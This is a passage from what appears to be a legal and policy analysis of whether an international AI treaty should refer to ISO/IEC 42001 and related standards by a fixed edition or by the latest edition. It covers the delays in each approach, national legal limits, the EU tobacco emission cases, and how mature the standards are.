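Dhiman dates the publication of ISO/IEC 42001 to December 2023, 44 months after SC 42 accepted the justification study and 38 months after it approved the project plan. Some of the content must be newer than the plan, because national bodies could ask for changes during drafting and voting. But a committee has to stop adding material at some point, and whatever it learns afterwards must wait for an amendment or the next edition.

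A European draft standard on the cybersecurity of AI systems, prEN 18282, was missing relevant research even before its publication. Security researchers have recently catalogued ways to attack AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by using other software. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that this work arrived after the drafting cycle and that the working documents do not yet reflect it.

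Standards committees can work faster if they have to. The AI committee of CEN and CENELEC, JTC 21, fell behind on the standards that support the EU's AI Act. In October 2025 the two bodies' technical boards asked it to set up a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, as CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains. The aim was to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. According to Nannini and colleagues, the boards also allowed those six drafts to go straight to publication after a positive enquiry vote. This saves time but removes a later chance for national bodies to correct the text.

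### A simple model of how old the rules are

The combined effect of these delays is easier to see in a simple model. Its numbers are only an illustration. Suppose that:

- the content of each edition is already *d* years old on the day of publication;
- the committee publishes a new edition every *T* years;
- under a static reference, the parties take *a* years to adopt each new edition.

With a dynamic reference, the content in force is *d* years old when an edition appears and *d* + *T* years old when the next edition replaces it *T* years later. If it ages steadily, its average age is *d* + *T*/2.

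With a static reference, the parties start applying the edition *a* years after publication, when its content is *d* + *a* years old. They keep it until they adopt the next one, *T* years later, so the content reaches an age of *d* + *a* + *T*. Its average age over those *T* years is *d* + *a* + *T*/2.

If *d* is 1, *T* is 5 and *a* is 3, the average age is 3.5 years under a dynamic reference and 6.5 years under a static one. The table varies one assumption at a time.

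| Assumption | Dynamic: age in years (average) | Static: age in years (average) |
|---|---|---|
| *d* = 1, *T* = 5, *a* = 3 | 1 to 6 (3.5) | 4 to 9 (6.5) |
| Parties adopt each edition within three months | 1 to 6 (3.5) | 1.25 to 6.25 (3.75) |
| Parties adopt only every second edition | 1 to 6 (3.5) | 4 to 14 (9) |
| Committee publishes every two years | 1 to 3 (2) | 4 to 6 (5) |
| Committee keeps each edition for 17 years | 1 to 18 (9.5) | 4 to 21 (12.5) |

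As long as the parties adopt every edition, the difference between the two forms is always *a*. A dynamic reference removes only the treaty's delay, so in the first row developers still follow rules that are 3.5 years old on average, and sometimes six. That is a long time when AI models change substantially within a single year. The parties can shorten *a* by writing a better procedure, but *d* and *T* depend on SC 42 and the national bodies that vote on its drafts.

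The one-year figure for *d* is low, given that ISO/IEC 42001 took more than three years from project plan to publication. A higher figure would raise both averages equally. Normative references can also make parts of a standard much older than the rest. In 2026, a developer following the latest edition of ISO/IEC 23894 has to use a vocabulary from 2009.

The time the parties would take to adopt a new edition is harder to estimate. CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286, a quality management standard for the AI Act, on 12 July 2026, and a European Commission decision gave it legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. That delay was about three months, as in the second row of the table. However, the EU had requested this standard for its own law, and a single executive body could approve it.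 CEN and CENELEC took about a year to adopt the international standard ISO/IEC 23894 without changes, and more than two years to do the same for ISO/IEC 42001. An amendment that dozens of national parliaments have to ratify could easily take three years or longer.

If the parties take three months to adopt a new edition, the static treaty's rules are barely older than the dynamic treaty's, and governments still decide on each edition before it binds them. The case for dynamic reference therefore depends heavily on how long the parties would take to update a static one.

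### When nobody updates the text

In the model, the parties eventually adopt new editions. If they never did, a treaty fixed to ISO/IEC 42001:2023 would, on the model's other assumptions, apply 18-year-old rules in 2040. By then ISO and IEC might have withdrawn the edition and certifiers would probably have abandoned it, but developers would still have to follow it for the treaty while following a newer one for their customers. Where the two conflicted, developers could not comply with both.

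The committee might also leave the standard unchanged. Under the new ISO/IEC Directives, a single confirmation of the longest kind could keep a first edition in place for the 17 years in the last row of the table. A dynamic reference doesn't help the parties in those years, because there is no new edition to adopt. Once the static treaty has been updated to the current edition, developers under both treaties follow the same text.

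Relying on an old edition is not always a problem, because its rules may still be good. ISO reviewed and confirmed ISO 31000:2018 in 2023, so a government that had fixed that edition in 2018 would have lost nothing in the following years. Even the 2018 edition made "very few technical changes" to the previous one, according to BSI. General advice on managing risk ages slowly, but detailed rules for testing AI models would probably become outdated sooner.

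If the fixed edition becomes outdated, a static reference has the small advantage of showing the year in the treaty. Anyone reading "ISO/IEC 42001:2023" in 2040 would see that the rules were old. A reference to "the latest edition of ISO/IEC 42001" would still sound current, even if that edition dated from 2023.

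## What do states accept when they agree to follow future editions?

A State that ratifies a treaty with a dynamic reference to ISO/IEC 42001 lets national standards bodies, including those from countries that have not joined, change its obligations. Brazil made a similar complaint about the OECD's export credit rules in the aircraft dispute, and the WTO panel answered that all the members had agreed to the clause referring to those rules. The complaint has more force for AI standards, because the export credit rules at least came from governments.

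### Who votes on a new edition

In December 2020, ISO listed 31 participating and 16 observing members in SC 42. If a hundred States joined an AI treaty and the committee were still that size, more than half of those States would have no member in it.

SC 42's parent committee, JTC 1, covers the whole of information technology. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *JTC 1 Business Plan 2025* (2026), 47 national bodies and more than 4,500 experts take part in JTC 1's work. For its plenary meeting in São Paulo in May 2026, ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026) listed 25 participating national bodies. Ten were from EU member states, two from Africa (Nigeria and South Africa) and one from Latin America (Brazil). The list also included the United States, China and Russia. SC 42 has its own membership, so these figures are only a rough guide to who takes part in the AI work.

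A treaty party outside SC 42 can do little to stop a revision it dislikes. Its national body can vote on the draft at the enquiry stage, but that vote counts only towards the second test, under which a draft fails if more than a quarter of all votes are negative. If all 31 participating members of SC 42 and this one outside body voted, opponents would need nine negative votes out of 32. If 19 outside bodies voted, opponents would need 13 out of 50. A dissatisfied government would therefore need allies in at least eight other countries, and their standards bodies would all have to give technical reasons, because a political objection to the new edition would not count.

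Even a State with a vote may not control it. DIN, which represents Germany in ISO, is a private association whose members are companies and other legal entities. *DIN-Normen und Rechtssetzung* (2019), a briefing from the German parliament's research service, describes a contract that DIN signed with the federal government in 1975. DIN promised to take the public interest into account and to give the government seats on its committees' steering bodies on request. But the contract gives the government no power to supervise DIN or intervene in its work, so German ministers could ask DIN to vote against a new edition of ISO/IEC 42001 but could not order it to.

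The EU has dealt with a similar problem over wine. Some EU rules automatically follow recommendations of the International Organisation of Vine and Wine, which the EU has not joined. In *Germany v Council* (C-399/12, 2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that these recommendations have legal effects in the EU, so the EU's Council can settle a common position before the organisation votes. This works because the organisation's members are States, and EU governments can instruct their own delegates. Governments in an AI treaty could coordinate too, but many would have to persuade a private body instead of instructing it.

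Companies also help write the standards. *Rules Behind Paywall* (Volpato, 2021) describes ISO as a private organisation made up mostly of experts and representatives from business, and warns that the most powerful companies in a field can capture the process. EU law gives outside groups limited guarantees of transparency and participation in the European standards bodies, but not in ISO. Volpato adds that NGOs often face legal and practical obstacles to taking part in ISO committees. Under a dynamic reference, AI developers could therefore help rewrite the duties the treaty places on them.

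A good reason to involve companies is that they have the technical knowledge to regulate information technology, which governments often lack, as Sterz, Werner and Raabe point out in *Kostenfreie ISO-Normen für alle?*. They add that standards bodies can revise a text faster than a parliament can pass a law, though this advantage is smaller for ISO/IEC 42001, which took more than three years to write.

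### Does a dynamic reference delegate legislative power?

ISO and IEC maintain that a government does not delegate legislative power by referring to a standard. This is convincing for a static reference, where the legislature can read the edition and the rule changes only when the legislature acts again, but less convincing for a dynamic one.

Suppose a treaty requires developers to conform to the latest edition of ISO/IEC 42001, and a new edition adds a duty to keep certain safety records for ten years. A developer that could delete its old records the day before publication would breach the treaty by deleting them the day after. Only the vote of the national bodies changed the developer's position, so those bodies used delegated power. ISO and IEC could reply that the treaty makes the standard binding, and that the committee did not set out to make law. But delegated power always gets its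 force from an earlier act, as when a minister issues regulations that a statute makes binding.

A better argument for dynamic reference is that the States agreed to follow future editions. When they ratified the treaty, they knew how ISO and IEC make standards, and nothing in international law prevents them from accepting the results in advance. Their agreement makes the delegation lawful between the parties, even though no parliament can judge an unwritten edition. Parliaments accept a similar uncertainty when they let ministers write detailed rules, but they can question or dismiss a minister, and they have no such power over SC 42.

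Supporters can also say that the parties are free to take the power back, but this is harder under a treaty than under national law. The German research service points out that if a standard gets in the way of a statute, the legislature can delete the reference and write the technical rules itself. A State that wants to delete a treaty clause needs the other parties to agree to an amendment, and under the default rules of the Vienna Convention the amendment binds only the parties that accept it.

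A State can withdraw from the treaty if the treaty provides for it. If it does not, Article 56 of the Vienna Convention allows withdrawal only where the parties intended to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and requires at least twelve months' notice. Withdrawing would also mean giving up the entire treaty to escape one revision. Governments might do this over a severe change, but probably not over a series of small unwelcome ones.

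### National limits on following future editions

Some countries restrict dynamic references in their own law. American federal agencies can give an outside publication the force of law through "incorporation by reference", which needs approval from the Director of the Federal Register. The Code of Federal Regulations (2018), at 1 CFR 51.1(f), limits this to the approved edition: "Future amendments or revisions of the publication are not included." According to the eCFR, the online edition of the code, the agency must state the publication's date and edition and where people can examine and obtain copies. An agency therefore could not simply tell developers to follow "the latest edition of ISO/IEC 42001".

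Agencies have not always respected the limit. A Federal Register notice reviewing experience since 1967 found many references to old editions of publications, even though the agencies were enforcing the later editions. A company could have followed the edition cited in the regulation and still failed an inspection. The notice favoured withdrawing all existing approvals and making agencies apply again.

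The French objection to "sliding" references in national regulations directly contradicts ISO and IEC's claim about delegation. Picard and Fremaux regard an automatic update as an illegal sub-delegation of regulatory power to a private body. Swiss doctrine is similar. A collection of case law from the Swiss federal administration records the view that direct dynamic references are in principle not allowed at federal level, because they raise concerns about the separation of powers, legal certainty and democracy.

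German constitutional doctrine is more flexible and does not forbid dynamic references outright. It applies a strict test when someone other than the legislature writes the text, because the reference then moves lawmaking power in a hidden way. According to Sterz and colleagues, lawyers question whether dynamic references to private standards satisfy the duty to publish the law and have enough parliamentary legitimacy. Germany still uses them, and Sterz and colleagues cite one in a regulation on the IT security of government online portals. The regulation on autonomous vehicles has a static reference.

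A treaty that obliged its parties to impose criminal penalties on developers for breaching future editions of a standard would be hard to reconcile with a ruling of Germany's constitutional court, the Bundesverfassungsgericht. In case 2 BvL 1/15, the court held that people must normally be able to foresee from the wording of a criminal law whether their conduct is punishable. A criminal law may refer to other rules if it makes clear which ones.

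Germany also uses industry's knowledge while keeping the final decision. Companies that run critical infrastructure can draft a security standard for their own sector, but it has no special legal effect until the federal office for information security declares it suitable. That declaration expires after two years.

### Carrying out a dynamic duty at home

Suppose the United States joins a treaty with a dynamic reference, and ISO and IEC publish a second edition of ISO/IEC 42001 on 1 March 2030. The responsible agency has to propose a new rule, consult the public and obtain approval. If this takes eighteen months, the treaty requires the second edition from March 2030 while American law requires the first until September 2031. During those months, developers who follow the first edition comply with American law, but the United States is in breach of the treaty. Under Article 27 of the Vienna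 Convention, a State cannot use its national law to justify a breach.

Congress could pass a statute that handles AI standards differently, since 1 CFR 51.1(f) is only a regulation. In countries where the obstacle is constitutional, the government would have more trouble removing it and might have to refuse to ratify or, if the treaty permits, ratify with a reservation that excludes automatic updates.

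A dynamic reference therefore speeds up changes to the treaty more than changes to the rules developers face. The delay moves into national law and varies by country. Developers in a country that allows automatic references would have to switch to the new edition at once, while their competitors elsewhere might have another year or two. This undermines one of the main arguments for dynamic reference, that updates reach everyone at the same time. The treaty could give every party a fixed period, such as two years, to bring a new edition into national law. This would avoid an automatic breach, but the delay would be similar to that of a well-run static treaty.

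### The tobacco case

Since 2018, Dutch and EU courts have dealt with a law that refers to ISO standards without giving the year of the edition. The law, Directive 2014/40, limits the tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide that cigarettes sold in the EU may emit. Under Article 4(1), laboratories measure these emissions using ISO 4387, ISO 10315 and ISO 8454, and check the accuracy of the results using ISO 8243. The EU set the limits, but test results depend on ISO's methods.

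Critics say the ISO test makes cigarettes look less harmful than they are. The filters have tiny holes that let in air and dilute the smoke. The test leaves these holes open, but smokers partly cover them with their fingers and lips. DutchNews.nl (2022) reported that the Dutch public health institute found up to 26 times the permitted amount of tar when it tested cigarettes with the holes covered. *So the tobacco industry can just keep on cheating?*, an article on the anti-smoking website TabakNee, puts average emissions in real use at two to three times the measured level.

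In 2018 the Youth Smoking Prevention Foundation, a Dutch campaign group, and 14 other applicants asked the Dutch product safety authority to enforce the limits for cigarettes "used as intended" and to take cigarettes that exceeded the limits off the market. They wanted it to use a different test, known as Canadian Intense. The authority refused, so the applicants went to court in Rotterdam. That court asked the Court of Justice whether Article 4(1) was valid.

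The Court upheld it in February 2022, in case C-160/20. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Filter cigarettes* (2022), its press release on the judgment, the Court rejected several objections:

- The EU legislature may refer to standards from a body such as ISO, as long as the reference is clear, precise and predictable in its effect.
- The tobacco industry had helped to write these standards at ISO, but this alone did not make the reference invalid. The World Health Organization's tobacco treaty requires governments to protect their policies from the industry's interests, but does not prohibit all participation by the industry.
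- The studies criticising the method were more recent than the directive, which the EU adopted in April 2014, so the Court could not use them to assess its validity.

A court that followed the last point would judge a dynamic reference by what the legislature knew when it adopted the reference. Later evidence that the standard was inadequate would be a reason for the legislature to change the law, but not for the court to strike it down.

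The EU had not published the ISO standards in its Official Journal, where it publishes its laws. The Court held that the directive was still valid, but that without publication the standards could not bind the general public. They did bind manufacturers, who could get the official text from national standards bodies. If the standards did not bind the foundation, the Dutch court would have to look for a method that suited the way people actually smoke and gave a high level of health protection.

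The Rotterdam court then ruled in the campaigners' favor. It held that the foundation did not have to accept the ISO method, and that the method was inconsistent with the directive because it ignored the blocked holes. The Dutch authorities and several tobacco companies, including Philip Morris and British American Tobacco, opposed the campaigners in the appeal, and the appeal court sent further questions to the Court of Justice.

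In April 2026 the Court ruled against the foundation on the main point in case C-155/24. The operative part of the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Nederlandse Voedsel- en Warenautoriteit and Others* (2026) provides that people who have had access to the official text of the standards cannot demand another method merely because the EU never published the standards. The foundation had seen the text, so it had to accept the ISO method. *Cigarette emissions* (2026), by the French campaign group National Committee Against Smoking, concludes that only the EU institutions can now change the method, in particular the European Commission, which has the power to adapt it to scientific progress.

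After eight years, the campaigners had strong evidence against the standard, but no court would set it aside. They can still lobby the Commission, which has the power to replace a bad method. An AI treaty with a dynamic reference might give nobody that power unless the drafters assigned it to a treaty body.

The case also shows how much a measuring method can matter. Before the 2022 judgment, the Court's adviser, Advocate General Saugmandsgaard Øe, argued that the ISO method was merely accessory to the emission limits. Volpato disagreed because the method affects what manufacturers may put in their cigarettes, and the test results support that view. States could write a strict limit into an AI treaty and still lose control of that limit by leaving the test method to future editions of a standard.

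The rulings do not settle whether an undated reference in EU law follows later revisions. Article 4(1) does not specify editions, but the parties argued about whether to use the ISO method, not about which version to use.

### Access to standards that people must follow

*Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes* (2026), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, did give the campaigners a right to read the ISO standards. Under the judgment, a group trying to check whether cigarettes comply must have access that is "general, effective, without charge and non-discriminatory", and the EU must bear the cost, including where intellectual property rights protect the standards.

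The Court had already moved in this direction in March 2024, in *Public.Resource.Org* (C-588/21 P). Two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, had sought access to harmonised European standards on toy safety. The law presumes that a product is compliant if it meets such standards. Kanevskaia explains in *Is it really all about the money?* that the Court held that these standards form part of EU law and should be freely available. Manufacturers can comply with the law in other ways, so the right of access also covers standards that are not compulsory. Access is not quite immediate, however, because people have to apply to the Commission for it, as Sterz and colleagues note.

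French law similarly requires that the public be able to consult mandatory standards free of charge. The Conseil d'État held this in *Fédération nationale des mines et de l'énergie* (2016), a case about an order that made an electrical standard mandatory although people could read it only by buying it from AFNOR, the French standards body. According to a summary by DREAL Auvergne-Rhône-Alpes (2017), a regional environment office, the court annulled provisions in July 2017 that made several standards mandatory, because the environment minister had not first made sure that they were free to read.

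None of this abolishes copyright. CEN and CENELEC (2026) welcomed the latest tobacco judgment and stressed that the Court had not ruled on whether copyright in the standards exists. A 2003 German law preserves the copyright in a private standard when a statute merely refers to it, but requires the owner to license the standard to other publishers on reasonable terms. Standards bodies rely on sales to pay for their work. In an interview with KAN (2023), a German body that works on workplace safety and standards, DIN warned before the 2024 judgment that losing copyright protection could separate European standards from international ones.

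An AI treaty would need its own way to fund public access to the standards, because most of its parties would be outside the EU and no common budget would pay for it. With a static reference, the parties could buy the right to publish one edition. With a dynamic reference, they would need that right for every later edition too, and once the treaty depended on the standard, ISO and IEC would be in a strong position to set the price. Before adopting the treaty, the parties would do better to negotiate a licence that covers future editions. Otherwise, a country with a rule like France's might be unable to enforce a new edition until someone had paid to make it public.

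### How a dynamic reference can fail

A dynamic reference relies on ISO and IEC to keep publishing suitable editions under the same number. The table shows what could happen if they do not, using the example of a treaty that requires developers to conform to "the latest edition of ISO/IEC 42001".

| Event | Effect on the treaty |
|---|---|
| ISO and IEC withdraw the standard without replacing it. | One party could argue that the last edition still applies, and another that the duty has ended. |
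| SC 42 splits the standard and moves some requirements into a new document. | Developers no longer have to meet the requirements that moved. |
| ISO and IEC give the standard a new number. | The treaty names a document that no longer exists, and the parties may disagree about whether the renumbered one counts. |
| SC 42 weakens the standard, for example by changing "shall" to "should". | A requirement becomes mere advice, and no government has to approve the change. |
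| The national bodies cannot agree on a revision. | The old edition remains the latest one for as long as the disagreement lasts. |

Withdrawal and renumbering are fairly ordinary events. In June 2014, ISO and IEC withdrew their own guide on referring to standards in legislation, according to the catalogue entry for Guide 15 from ISO/IEC (1977). In 2007, they renumbered a well-known information security standard from ISO/IEC 17799 to ISO/IEC 27002. Drafters can prepare for renumbering by including declared replacements in the reference, and for withdrawal by stating that the last edition continues to apply.

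Weakening and deadlock are harder to solve through wording, and the voting rules make deadlock more likely than weakening. If only SC 42's 31 participating members vote, loosening a standard takes 24 votes, but blocking a stricter one takes only eight. Governments that fear a sudden loosening can ask for a period in which to object before a new edition takes effect. An objection period would not help with deadlock, because there would be no new edition to object to. To get past deadlock, the parties would need the power to adopt a stricter rule themselves.

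## How mature are ISO/IEC 42001, ISO/IEC 23894 and the related AI standards?

Following future editions of a standard is riskier when the standard is young, because its committee has more left to settle. SC 42's main AI standards (ISO/IEC 42001, ISO/IEC 23894 and three standards that support them) are all still in their first editions, and the oldest dates from July 2022.

### Tests of maturity

A company choosing a standard may care mainly about whether its customers recognise it. A treaty needs more than that, because governments have to enforce the duty and their rivals have to trust the result. These questions help to show whether a standard is ready:

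- Does it contain requirements or only guidance? Inspectors can find a clear breach only of a requirement.
- Can an outside body certify that an organisation conforms to it?
- How many editions has it had? A second edition gives the committee a chance to fix problems that users found in the first.
- Are there trained auditors, and does anyone check their work?
- Do different auditors reach the same result about the same organisation? If they do not, developers can look for a lenient one.
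- Is there evidence that organisations that conform cause less harm?
- Do rival states use it?

### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

India's edition of ISO/IEC 42001, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), is identical to the international text. The main requirements, in clauses 4 to 10, take up only about twelve pages. They follow a cycle known as plan-do-check-act:

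- **Plan.** Under clause 4, the organisation works out what affects its use of AI, who has an interest in it, and which activities the management system will cover. Clause 5 makes top management responsible for an AI policy and for assigning roles. Clause 6 covers objectives and the planning of risk and impact assessments.
- **Do.** Clause 7 deals with resources, staff competence and documents. Under clause 8, the organisation carries out the assessments it planned.
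- **Check.** Clause 9 requires monitoring, internal audits and reviews by management.
- **Act.** Clause 10 requires the organisation to correct failures and keep improving.

The risk assessment starts from the organisation's own objectives for AI, while the impact assessment starts from the people and societies that a system could affect. A bank that uses AI to approve loans would consider in its risk assessment whether the model might approve too many bad loans, and in its impact assessment what happens to people the model wrongly refuses.

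ISO/IEC 42001 lets each organisation decide much of the content of its AI management system. Its introduction says the standard "avoids specific guidance on management processes", so an organisation can combine other frameworks with its own experience. The organisation also sets its own AI objectives.

Clause 4.3 of ISO/IEC 42001 lets an organisation determine the scope of its management system, and the definitions limit "organization" to the part within that scope. A developer could therefore obtain a certificate for its customer service products and leave out its research division. If a treaty only required developers to "conform to ISO/IEC 42001:2023", that developer might claim to comply. The drafters would need to add that the scope must include all the AI systems the treaty covers.

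### The 38 controls

Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 adds 38 controls, which are specific measures for managing AI, grouped under nine objectives. NIST, the US standards institute, compared the final draft of the standard with its own AI risk framework, and the control numbers in that comparison show how the 38 are divided among the objectives.

| Group in Annex A | Controls | Example of a subject |
|---|---|---|
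| A.2 Policies | 3 | Reviewing the AI policy |
| A.3 Internal organisation | 2 | Roles and responsibilities |
| A.4 Resources | 5 | Documenting data and computing resources |
| A.5 Impact assessment | 4 | Effects on individuals and groups |
| A.6 System life cycle | 9 | Verification and validation |
| A.7 Data | 5 | Where data came from |
| A.8 Information for others | 4 | Communicating incidents |
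| A.9 Use of AI systems | 3 | Keeping to the intended use |
| A.10 Suppliers and customers | 3 | Allocating responsibilities |

An organisation does not have to apply every control in Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001. As RiskProfs' *ISO 42001 Annex A Controls List* explains, it identifies its risks, selects the controls that apply and justifies leaving out the others. It records these choices in a Statement of Applicability. According to Certify Consulting, a firm that prepares companies for certification, clause 6.1.3 requires this document, which must list every Annex A control and state whether each applies.

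Two developers can therefore hold the same certificate while applying different controls. This is reasonable for a standard meant for every kind of organisation, since a small firm that only buys AI software has little use for controls on designing it. A treaty that applies only to AI developers could remove some of the choice: "A developer shall treat controls A.5.2 to A.5.5 of ISO/IEC 42001:2023 as applicable." The reference must include the year, as must any reference to a single clause.

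The status of Annex B is less clear. Its 25 pages explain how to apply the controls, and the table of contents labels it "normative", which normally means that users must follow it. But its title is "Implementation guidance for AI controls". To avoid an argument about whether this guidance binds developers, drafters would have to settle the question in the treaty.

### How an auditor might check one control

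Control A.5.4 concerns a system's effects on individuals and groups. An auditor examining a company that sells software for ranking job applicants might begin with the Statement of Applicability. The company could hardly justify excluding this control there, because its software affects people's chances of finding work.

The auditor would then ask for the company's impact assessment procedure (control A.5.2) and check who carries out the assessments, when, and who approves them. Next, the auditor would choose a few products and ask to see their written assessments. One of these might examine whether the software ranks older applicants below younger ones with similar experience.

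If the company assessed a product in January and replaced its underlying model in March without repeating the assessment, the auditor would ask why. The auditor could also interview the staff who wrote the assessment to check that they were competent to do so, and trace one of their findings to see what management did about it. If the company had skipped a step, the auditor would record a nonconformity, which clause 10 requires the company to correct.

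The auditor would not normally run the software on test applications or decide how large a gap between age groups is acceptable. A company that measured a gap, recorded it and accepted it under its own criteria could still pass, unless the law set a stricter limit. So a certificate is fairly good evidence that a company has a working process, but much weaker evidence that its products are safe.

NIST's comparison shows the same difference. One outcome in its framework is that an AI system "is demonstrated to be safe" and its remaining risk stays within the organisation's tolerance. The matching parts of ISO/IEC 42001 cover risk assessment, verification, monitoring and event logging. These activities help a company find out whether a system is safe, but a company can complete all of them and find that the system is unsafe.

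### ISO/IEC 23894 and the difficulty of enforcing advice

ISO/IEC 23894:2023 went through the same national voting process as ISO/IEC 42001, but it contains only guidance. It takes the general risk management advice in ISO 31000:2018 and in some places adds points about AI. For example, ISO 31000 recommends involving stakeholders, and ISO/IEC 23894 adds that they can help to define what counts as fair or biased in an AI system. ISO 31000 also recommends responding to new risks as they emerge, and ISO/IEC 23894 advises organisations to set up structures for spotting them, partly because some AI systems continue to change while in use. Its three annexes cover common objectives, sources of risk, and how risk management relates to the stages of an AI system's life.

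A treaty could oblige developers to "comply with ISO/IEC 23894:2023", but an inspector would struggle to prove a breach. The standard describes seeking dialogue with "diverse internal and external groups" as important for organisations. If a developer consulted only its lawyers and investors about a new product, an inspector could call this inadequate. The developer could reply that the text is advice, that the standard allows any organisation to customise it, and that these were the groups that mattered in its case, and nothing in the standard would clearly prove the developer wrong.

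The drafters could specify that "should" in the standard means "shall" for the purposes of the treaty. That would make the advice binding, but SC 42 wrote it for voluntary use, and much of it is too general to work as a rule. A more practical clause would require developers to keep records: "Developers shall record how they have applied each recommendation in ISO/IEC 23894:2023, and give reasons for any that they have not applied." An inspector can check whether the records exist and whether the reasons make sense.

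### The supporting standards

ISO/IEC 42005, published in May 2025, gives guidance on the impact assessments that ISO/IEC 42001 requires. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) describes it as helping organisations identify, evaluate and document how a system and its foreseeable uses may affect people and society. An organisation can conform to ISO/IEC 42001 without using ISO/IEC 42005, because the only normative reference in ISO/IEC 42001 is to ISO/IEC 22989. If treaty drafters wanted developers to follow this more detailed guidance, they would have to name ISO/IEC 42005 separately, and the treaty would then have the same enforcement problem as with ISO/IEC 23894.

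ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, applies to the certification bodies that audit AI developers. Accreditation bodies assess these certifiers in turn. Certifiers of every kind of management system already follow a general standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1. According to EVS's *New international standard sets rules for auditing AI management systems* (2025), ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements specific to AI, so that auditors have specialised knowledge of subjects such as data quality and transparency. Europe has been slower to adopt it. The public enquiry on the European version, CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 42006* (2026), ran from 11 August to 10 October 2026.

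For a treaty that relies on certificates, ISO/IEC 42006 may matter almost as much as ISO/IEC 42001. If the treaty doesn't require it, a party could recognise certificates from a local firm with no expertise in AI. The treaty could prevent this by stating, "A certificate counts under this Agreement only if an accredited body issued it in accordance with ISO/IEC 42006:2025."

ISO/IEC 22989:2022 supplies definitions, which a developer cannot conform to in any useful sense but which help to determine what the other standards cover. ISO/IEC 42001:2023 and ISO/IEC 23894 both cite the 2022 edition by date, so the amendment on generative AI will not apply to either of them.

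This group of standards is still growing. By September 2025, SC 42 had published 40 documents and was working on another 61. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1, the new projects included guidance on implementing ISO/IEC 42001, AI incident reporting, a series on testing AI systems and a framework for conformity assessment schemes. Many of the details a treaty would need may therefore appear in separate documents, which even a dynamic reference to ISO/IEC 42001 would not cover.

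### Certificates and evidence of their effects

Companies have been able to seek certification only since ISO/IEC 42001 was published in December 2023. A worldwide count of certificates is hard to find. The AI Governance Handbook's *International Standards (ISO/IEC)* (2026) names a few certified organisations, including the AI developer Anthropic, the software company UiPath and Changi Airport in Singapore. Anthropic received its certificate in January 2025, six months before ISO and IEC published their rules for AI certifiers.

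Older management system standards show how far and how quickly certification can spread. According to CQI's *2020 ISO Survey of Management System Standards reveals 17% increase in certifications*, organisations held 916,842 valid certificates for the quality standard ISO 9001 in 2020 and 44,499 for the information security standard ISO/IEC 27001. Certificates for ISO 45001, on health and safety at work, rose from 11,952 in 2018 to 190,481 in 2020, although many of the certified companies were moving from an older standard. A large number of certificates would show that ISO/IEC 42001 is practical and that customers want it, but not that certified companies cause less harm.

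Researchers could test whether auditors agree by sending two teams to the same company and comparing their findings. The teams would quite likely disagree, because the standard leaves so much to judgement. One auditor might accept a company's reasons for excluding a control when another would not. Companies also choose and pay their certifiers, which gives certifiers some reason to be lenient. Accreditation is partly meant to limit this problem, but the AI-specific rules that accreditors can use are less than eighteen months old.

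Measuring the effect on harm would be harder still. Careful companies are more likely to seek a certificate, so a lower rate of incidents among certified companies would not prove that the standard had prevented any. Researchers would need to compare similar companies before and after certification over several years. By December 2026, hardly any certificate could have run its full three years. For now, the case that ISO/IEC 42001 makes AI safer relies on the reasonable assumption that companies manage risks better when they have to look for them and write them down.

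### Use by rival states

SC 42 has included rival powers from the beginning. Its parent committee created it at a meeting in Vladivostok, it first met in Beijing, and its chair is American. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1, by September 2025 it had 49 participating and 26 observing members, and a third of its member countries were developing nations. If only the participating members voted, blocking a draft would take 13 negative votes, compared with eight in December 2020. A treaty with a hundred parties would still include at least 25 States with no member in the committee.

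Several countries have adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as a national standard. Besides the European and Indian editions, Standards Australia has published *AS ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2023). Adoption makes the text easier to use in national law and shows that these standards bodies found it acceptable. It does not oblige any company to follow the standard, and a country's seat in SC 42 is even weaker evidence that its developers follow it.

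ISO/IEC 42001 has little history as a legal reference. Colorado's original AI law let companies rely on it or NIST's framework as part of a legal defence, a form of indicative reference, but Dhiman notes that Colorado repealed and replaced that law in 2026.

The table applies the tests to the five international standards as they stood in December 2026.

| Test | 42001:2023 | 23894:2023 | 42005:2025 | 42006:2025 | 22989:2022 |
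|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements or guidance | Requirements, with some guidance | Guidance | Guidance | Requirements for certifiers | Definitions |
| Certifiable | Yes | No | No | Accreditors can assess certifiers against it | No |
| Editions | One | One | One | One | One, with amendments in progress |
| Qualified auditors | Yes, under AI-specific rules since July 2025 | None needed | None needed | Accreditation bodies | None needed |
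| Do auditors agree? | Too early to tell | Not applicable | Not applicable | Too early to tell | Not applicable |
| Does it reduce harm? | Plausible but unproven | Hard to measure, as nobody certifies users | Hard to measure, as nobody certifies users | Only indirectly | Not applicable |
| Use by rival states | Several national editions, little use in law | European edition | Too new to judge | European edition in preparation | National editions, including India's |

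Of the five standards, only ISO/IEC 42001 is one that a treaty could sensibly require developers to meet, and the treaty could accept their certificates only from bodies that meet ISO/IEC 42006. The other three are more useful for explaining duties that the treaty itself sets out.

### Why the EU wrote its own standard

The EU has already had to decide whether ISO/IEC 42001 was good enough to support a binding AI law. Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or law enforcement, to have a quality management system. ISO/IEC 42001 was an obvious candidate, but in May 2024 the European Commission's AI Office indicated that it was not fully aligned with the Act's final text, according to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. JTC 21, the European committee for AI standards, therefore developed a separate standard.

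The two texts have different purposes. As Dhiman explains, the Act regulates particular AI systems and the companies that sell or use them, so a company can run a good management system and still sell a product that breaks the Act. The European draft therefore defined quality as compliance with the Act's obligations. It also included annexes mapping its structure to ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO 9001, so that companies would not have to start again.

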